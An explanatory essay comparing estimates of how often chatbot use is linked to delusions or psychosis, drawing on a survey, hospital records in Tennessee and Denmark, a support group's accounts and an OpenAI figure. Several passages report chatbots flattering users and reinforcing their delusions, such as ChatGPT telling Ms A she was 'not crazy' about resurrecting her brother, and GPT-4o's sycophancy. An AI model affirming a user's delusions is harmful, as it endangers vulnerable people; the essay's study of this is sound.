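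ChatGPT first told her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept pressing it through another sleepless night and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It then told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was "not crazy". Several hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors gave her antipsychotic drugs, her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

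A friend who knew only that Ms A had been well before would have put her among Alexander's six cases, but one who knew about the stimulant would have put her in the risk group, which the strict rate excludes. Her history fits Alexander's account of mania better than his comparison with *folie à deux*, because she had lost sleep, her speech was pressured and her thoughts jumped from one subject to another. The exchange also resembles the loop he describes, since she brought the idea and the chatbot resisted before encouraging it.

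Ms A's delusions about her brother returned three months later, but too much had changed at once to identify the cause. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She relapsed even though she was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She also told her doctors that she had always been prone to "magical thinking". In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, says the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Pierre and colleagues conclude only that new delusions can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a first episode, but it doesn't establish whether Ms A would have had one that week without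 it.

### Whether the milder cases are psychosis

Most clinicians would readily call Ms A psychotic, but the 16 crackpots are harder to classify. They included people who had become very interested in crystals, and others who thought their chatbot had "awoken", but who otherwise remained mostly normal.

Nielsen and Osler think the popular label "AI psychosis" covers too much. In their view, psychosis involves estrangement from the world other people share and a rigid conviction that the person can no longer question. Someone may believe strange things, or fall in love with a chatbot, without losing touch with that shared world. They worry that calling such people psychotic will discourage them from talking to family or doctors. They also object to defining a condition by what the delusions are about. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe their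 neighbours are spying on them, but these conditions need different treatment. Technology has featured in delusions since at least 1810, when a doctor described a patient who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

There may be reason to treat chatbots differently from earlier technologies. *An Echo Chamber of One* accepts that delusions about technology are old, but says a chatbot's active part in building and elaborating them is arguably new. A recognised name for the condition might also prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use. But the paper warns that people already apply "AI psychosis" to mania without psychosis and to emotional dependence, and that existing diagnoses may cover many of the real cases. One possibility is acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly and usually passes within weeks. Moore and colleagues avoid the problem by using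 the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

That term does not settle whether the crackpots belong in the count, because many healthy people hold beliefs that resemble delusions. Mehta and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that clinically significant delusions differ from such beliefs in how much they preoccupy a person, how firmly the person holds them and how much distress they cause. If Alexander had asked about these three things, he could have distinguished an enthusiasm for crystals from the start of an illness.

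Leaving out all 16 crackpots would lower the loose rate only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 14,000. Whether to count them matters much more for cases with no known risk factor. If they count, about 1 person in 27,000 develops AI psychosis each year without a known risk factor, almost four times the strict rate.

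## Reactions to the post and later attempts to measure the same thing

An investigation of chatbots' behaviour published on Neon Vagabond cites Alexander's essay as background, alongside academic papers on the reported cases. His figures also came up in an online discussion of chatbots that claim to be sentient. One participant had collected 115 cases, not all of them delusional, and guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 altogether. Applying Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 to ChatGPT's 800 million users gave 8,000 cases, which is within that range.

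The participant conceded that the two numbers measured different things. They were also likely to match, because Alexander found so few strict cases that his estimate could range from 2,900 to 16,700 among 800 million people by chance alone. The calculation also applies a rate for the whole population to users only. If half the population used chatbots, the figure would double to 16,000.

Keith Sakata, the psychiatrist who had posted about twelve hospital patients two weeks before the essay, came to a similar view from his own cases. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he said that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but was speeding it up and making it more severe. Many of the twelve already had a mental illness, used drugs, or had a physical risk factor such as pregnancy or an infection. Like Alexander, he compared the phenomenon to *folie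 à deux*.

Sakata also compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer and cause many cases of it, though not every smoker gets it. Similarly, his cases fit Alexander's view that chatbots mostly amplify, but they don't show that the patients would have fallen ill without chatbots.

### Whether a billion users explain the cases

Some writers doubted that the cases needed any explanation. In a June blog post, *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, published two months before Alexander's survey, Masley (2025) pointed out that about a billion people used chatbots every week. Masley multiplied the number of people with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder by the share who have religious delusions, and concluded that 18 million people, or 1 in 444, are prone to such delusions. About 2.25 million of them would be chatbot users.

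Masley then assumed that 10,000 people believed a chatbot was God. That is 1 in 100,000 users, far fewer than are already prone to religious delusions, so the stories were not surprising. The apparent surge in April and May 2025 could be unsurprising too, because ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled around that time.

Masley's estimate of 1 in 100,000 happens to equal Alexander's strict rate but doesn't support it. Masley's estimate relies on a guess of 10,000 people, prompted by a news headline. That guess covers anyone with one particular belief, including people who were already ill, while the strict rate excludes people who were already ill.

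One critic objected that by assuming 10,000 cases, Masley had assumed that the problem was small, when for all anyone knew, chatbots were strengthening the delusions of all 2.25 million vulnerable users. The base-rate argument shows that there are enough vulnerable users for every reported case to be a coincidence, but not that chatbots leave those users no worse off. If chatbots worsened the delusions of one vulnerable user in a hundred, 22,500 people would be affected, and Masley's calculation would be the same.

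Masley also thought that users had to "wrestle" with ChatGPT before it would say anything crazy. Ms A did have to press it through the night, but Allan Brooks repeatedly asked it for criticism and got reassurance.

Other people thought psychosis was the wrong thing to count. In an online exchange in early August 2025, also before the essay, a sceptic argued that psychosis is common enough for coincidence to explain the cases. Another participant replied that the larger concern was people whose reasoning had deteriorated, in general or on one subject, without acute psychosis. Someone in that state might give up a career to perfect a theory of physics and never see a psychiatrist.

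Alexander's 16 crackpots belong to this milder group, but his survey would have missed many others like them because he asked about signs of AI psychosis. Few respondents would use that term for a friend who had only become too sure of a bad idea. The loose rate is therefore not an upper limit on how many people chatbots mislead.

### How common psychosis is without chatbots

The ordinary rate of psychosis is much better established than any figure for AI psychosis. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 177 studies, all from before ChatGPT, of adults under 65 who had a psychotic disorder for the first time. Pooling the studies that had enough data gave 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% range 22.0 to 31.7), or about 1 in 3,800.

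Alexander's loose rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, more than a third of the ordinary rate of first psychotic disorders. But most of his cases were crackpots or people who already had a psychotic illness, and neither group would count toward the ordinary rate. Without them, his loose rate is at most about 4 per 100,000. His strict rate of 1 per 100,000 is about 4% of the ordinary rate.

An increase that small would be very hard to detect. Rates varied so much between studies that Jongsma and colleagues put more weight on the variation than on the average. Part of the variation came from how researchers looked for cases. Studies that used population registers found 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as those that counted people when they first contacted a service. A change in a hospital's record-keeping could easily hide an effect of the size Alexander proposes, or create the appearance of one.

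The same figures help explain why psychiatrists disagree about what they are seeing. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis in the news. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that "the wave never came". But if Alexander is right, a clinic that sees a hundred people a year with a first psychotic episode should expect about four who meet the strict definition, and perhaps fifteen if everyone in the risk group is counted. The staff might not notice any of these cases unless they asked patients about chatbots.

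### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed a rise in patients with delusions about AI. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), this led Zachary Bergson and colleagues to search the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

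For the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the remaining 73 people and judged that 28 had AI psychosis, defined as psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had used chatbots in a neutral way, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

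Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%, or 1 in 7,700. The hospital figure is close to Alexander's unrounded estimate of 1 in 8,100, but it does not confirm his survey because the two fractions have little in common.

Alexander estimated the rate among his readers' friends, relatives and colleagues, most of whom were presumably not psychiatric patients. Bergson and colleagues included only people already receiving mental health care, who are much more likely than the general public to become psychotic. A rate of 1 in 7,700 among patients would therefore mean a lower rate among everyone in the area.

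Alexander treated his cases as one year's worth, but the Vanderbilt cases built up over almost three and a half years, averaging about eight a year. If all the patients had been in care for the whole period, the yearly rate would be 1 in 26,000. Many were probably in care for less time, which would bring the rate per year of care closer to 1 in 7,700.

The third difference works in the opposite direction. The search could find a case only if the clinician or patient had brought up chatbots and someone had written it down. It also excluded crackpots, who don't have a diagnosis of psychosis. Nobody knows how many cases the records missed, so the Vanderbilt figure can't be converted into a rate comparable to Alexander's.

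The study is more useful for estimating how often delusions about AI are connected to using it. Of the 56 patients whose psychosis involved AI in some way, half had no recorded chatbot use, though some of them may have used one without telling their doctor. A friend answering Alexander's survey might well have reported any of the 56 as a case of AI psychosis, and counting people who hadn't used a chatbot would make the loose rate too high.

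According to Psychiatric News, 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That is about one a month, up from one every four months. The number of users and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew over this period, so GPT-4o's greater sycophancy may not explain the whole increase.

### How a first episode can count as amplification

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case, using a scheme by Torous and two colleagues. In this scheme, a chatbot can be a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author that develops a harmful story with the user, or simply the object of the delusion. Lee's (2026) Korean article on the study, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, gives the full count as 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts, no co-authors and one case the raters could not classify.

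Amplifiers thus made up 64% of the cases, although 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode. A chatbot can still have symptoms to amplify in these patients because a first episode often follows a prodrome, a period of weeks or months in which a person becomes suspicious or withdrawn, or starts to see odd meanings in things, without yet being psychotic. Lehrer notes in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* that the scheme's definition of an amplifier includes a chatbot that worsens such symptoms.

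Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in this early stage are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot will discuss the question for as long as they like. In Alexander's survey, a friend who hadn't noticed the prodrome would have described such a patient as perfectly well before using the chatbot, so the patient would have counted towards the strict rate.

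Only 18% of the patients with neutral chatbot use and 29% of those with no recorded use were in a first episode. These differences may partly reflect how doctors take notes. Lee points out that first-episode patients have longer initial interviews, so doctors are more likely to record their chatbot use.

The study's results broadly match Alexander's on the balance between triggering and amplifying. Catalysts made up 3 of its 28 cases, or 11%, and his strict group made up 10% of his. With so few patients, though, the true share of catalysts could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%. The two studies also found similar shares of people with a history of psychosis. At Vanderbilt, 11 of the 28 patients (39%) were not in their first episode. In Alexander's survey, 19 of the 44 people left after excluding the crackpots (43%) already had a psychotic illness.

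The absence of cases in which a chatbot co-authored a delusion is less informative, because the Vanderbilt raters had only doctors' notes. A doctor who writes that a patient "has been talking to ChatGPT about the mission" has not recorded who thought of the mission. Chat logs from people who reported harm from chatbots show chatbots extending users' ideas and giving those ideas grand significance, which is very close to co-authorship.

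### The Danish records

Østergaard and two colleagues did a similar study in Denmark. They searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of "ChatGPT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name.

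The search found 126 patients, and two of the researchers read their notes. In 38 cases, chatbot use seemed to have done harm. Only 11 of these involved worsened delusions. Others involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, mania or compulsive use. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

The Danish study has one advantage over the American one: the size of its population is known. The psychiatric service covers a region of about 1.4 million people. If Alexander's rates applied there, the region would have about 140 new cases a year on the loose definition and 14 on the strict one. The researchers found 11 cases of worsened delusions in nearly three years, or about four a year. That is 1 in 350,000 residents a year, less than a third of the strict rate. However, the 11 cases were not restricted to people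 who had previously been well.

The gap doesn't refute Alexander's estimate. Doctors in the region did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search terms would have missed most other products. The period also began before ChatGPT existed and ended in the middle of the 2025 wave, so its yearly average understates the rate at the end. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase in such notes, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. He calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". The strict rate would require the records to contain fewer than one in three of the relevant cases, which is easy to believe. The loose rate would require them to contain about one in 35, which is less likely for people in full psychosis but quite possible if many of the cases are crackpots who never see a psychiatrist.

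### People who came forward

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* includes 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Only 30% of the accounts mentioned seeing a health professional, and 21% mentioned a hospital admission. These figures give some idea of how many cases stay out of medical records, but the group did not systematically ask everyone about treatment, so the true shares may be higher.

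These people chose to report harm, and nobody knows how many others could have reported it, so their accounts cannot be used to calculate a rate. Clinicians who read the accounts found delusions in 102 of them, or 55%.

Earlier psychosis appears in 5.9% of the accounts, compared with 19 of Alexander's 60 cases, or 32%. This gap may not mean that chatbots harm many more previously healthy people than he thought, because the form for relatives and friends, who supplied almost half the accounts, had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 8.4% reported a psychotic disorder and 55% some psychiatric diagnosis. People with long-standing schizophrenia may also be less likely to blame a chatbot for a new episode, or to look for a support group that does.

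The accounts also bear on how far to trust Alexander's sorting of cases. Relatives and friends described what seemed to be a new mental illness in 59% of their accounts, compared with 32% for people writing about themselves. They may have been reporting more severe cases, or they may have known less about the person's earlier mental health. Almost all of Alexander's information was also second-hand. Pairs of clinically experienced raters agreed only moderately on whether these short accounts described delusions, with a score of 0.52 where 1 is perfect agreement.

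### OpenAI's figure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1 in 1,400, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Lee sets this figure beside the Vanderbilt result but warns against comparing them directly. The table shows how much the available numbers differ in what they count.

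| Figure | What it counts | Among whom | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's loose rate | All cases that respondents reported | People close to his readers | Treated as one year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Alexander's strict rate | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | People close to his readers | Treated as one year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ordinary incidence | First episode of any psychotic disorder | Adults under 65 | One year | 1 in 3,800 |
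| Vanderbilt records | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | Almost three and a half years | 28 patients, or 1 in 7,700 |
| Danish records | Delusions that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Almost three years | 11 patients, or 1 in 4,900 |
| Support group's accounts | Delusions in reports of harm | 185 people's accounts | Six months of collection | 102 accounts, no rate |
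| OpenAI's estimate | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 1 in 1,400 |

OpenAI's figure is a weekly prevalence and Alexander's loose rate is a yearly incidence, so the real gap is wider than the sevenfold difference between the two numbers. In the support group's accounts, symptoms had typically lasted about four months. If that holds for Alexander's cases, his loose rate implies that about 1 person in 30,000 is ill at any one time, and OpenAI's figure is about twenty times that.

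People whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT probably account for most of this gap. Masley's base-rate argument is stronger here than for the press stories, because OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs, whatever the cause. By Masley's figures, 64 million people worldwide have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, about 1 in 125. If they use ChatGPT as much as everyone else, and one in eleven of them shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, they would account for the entire 0.07%.
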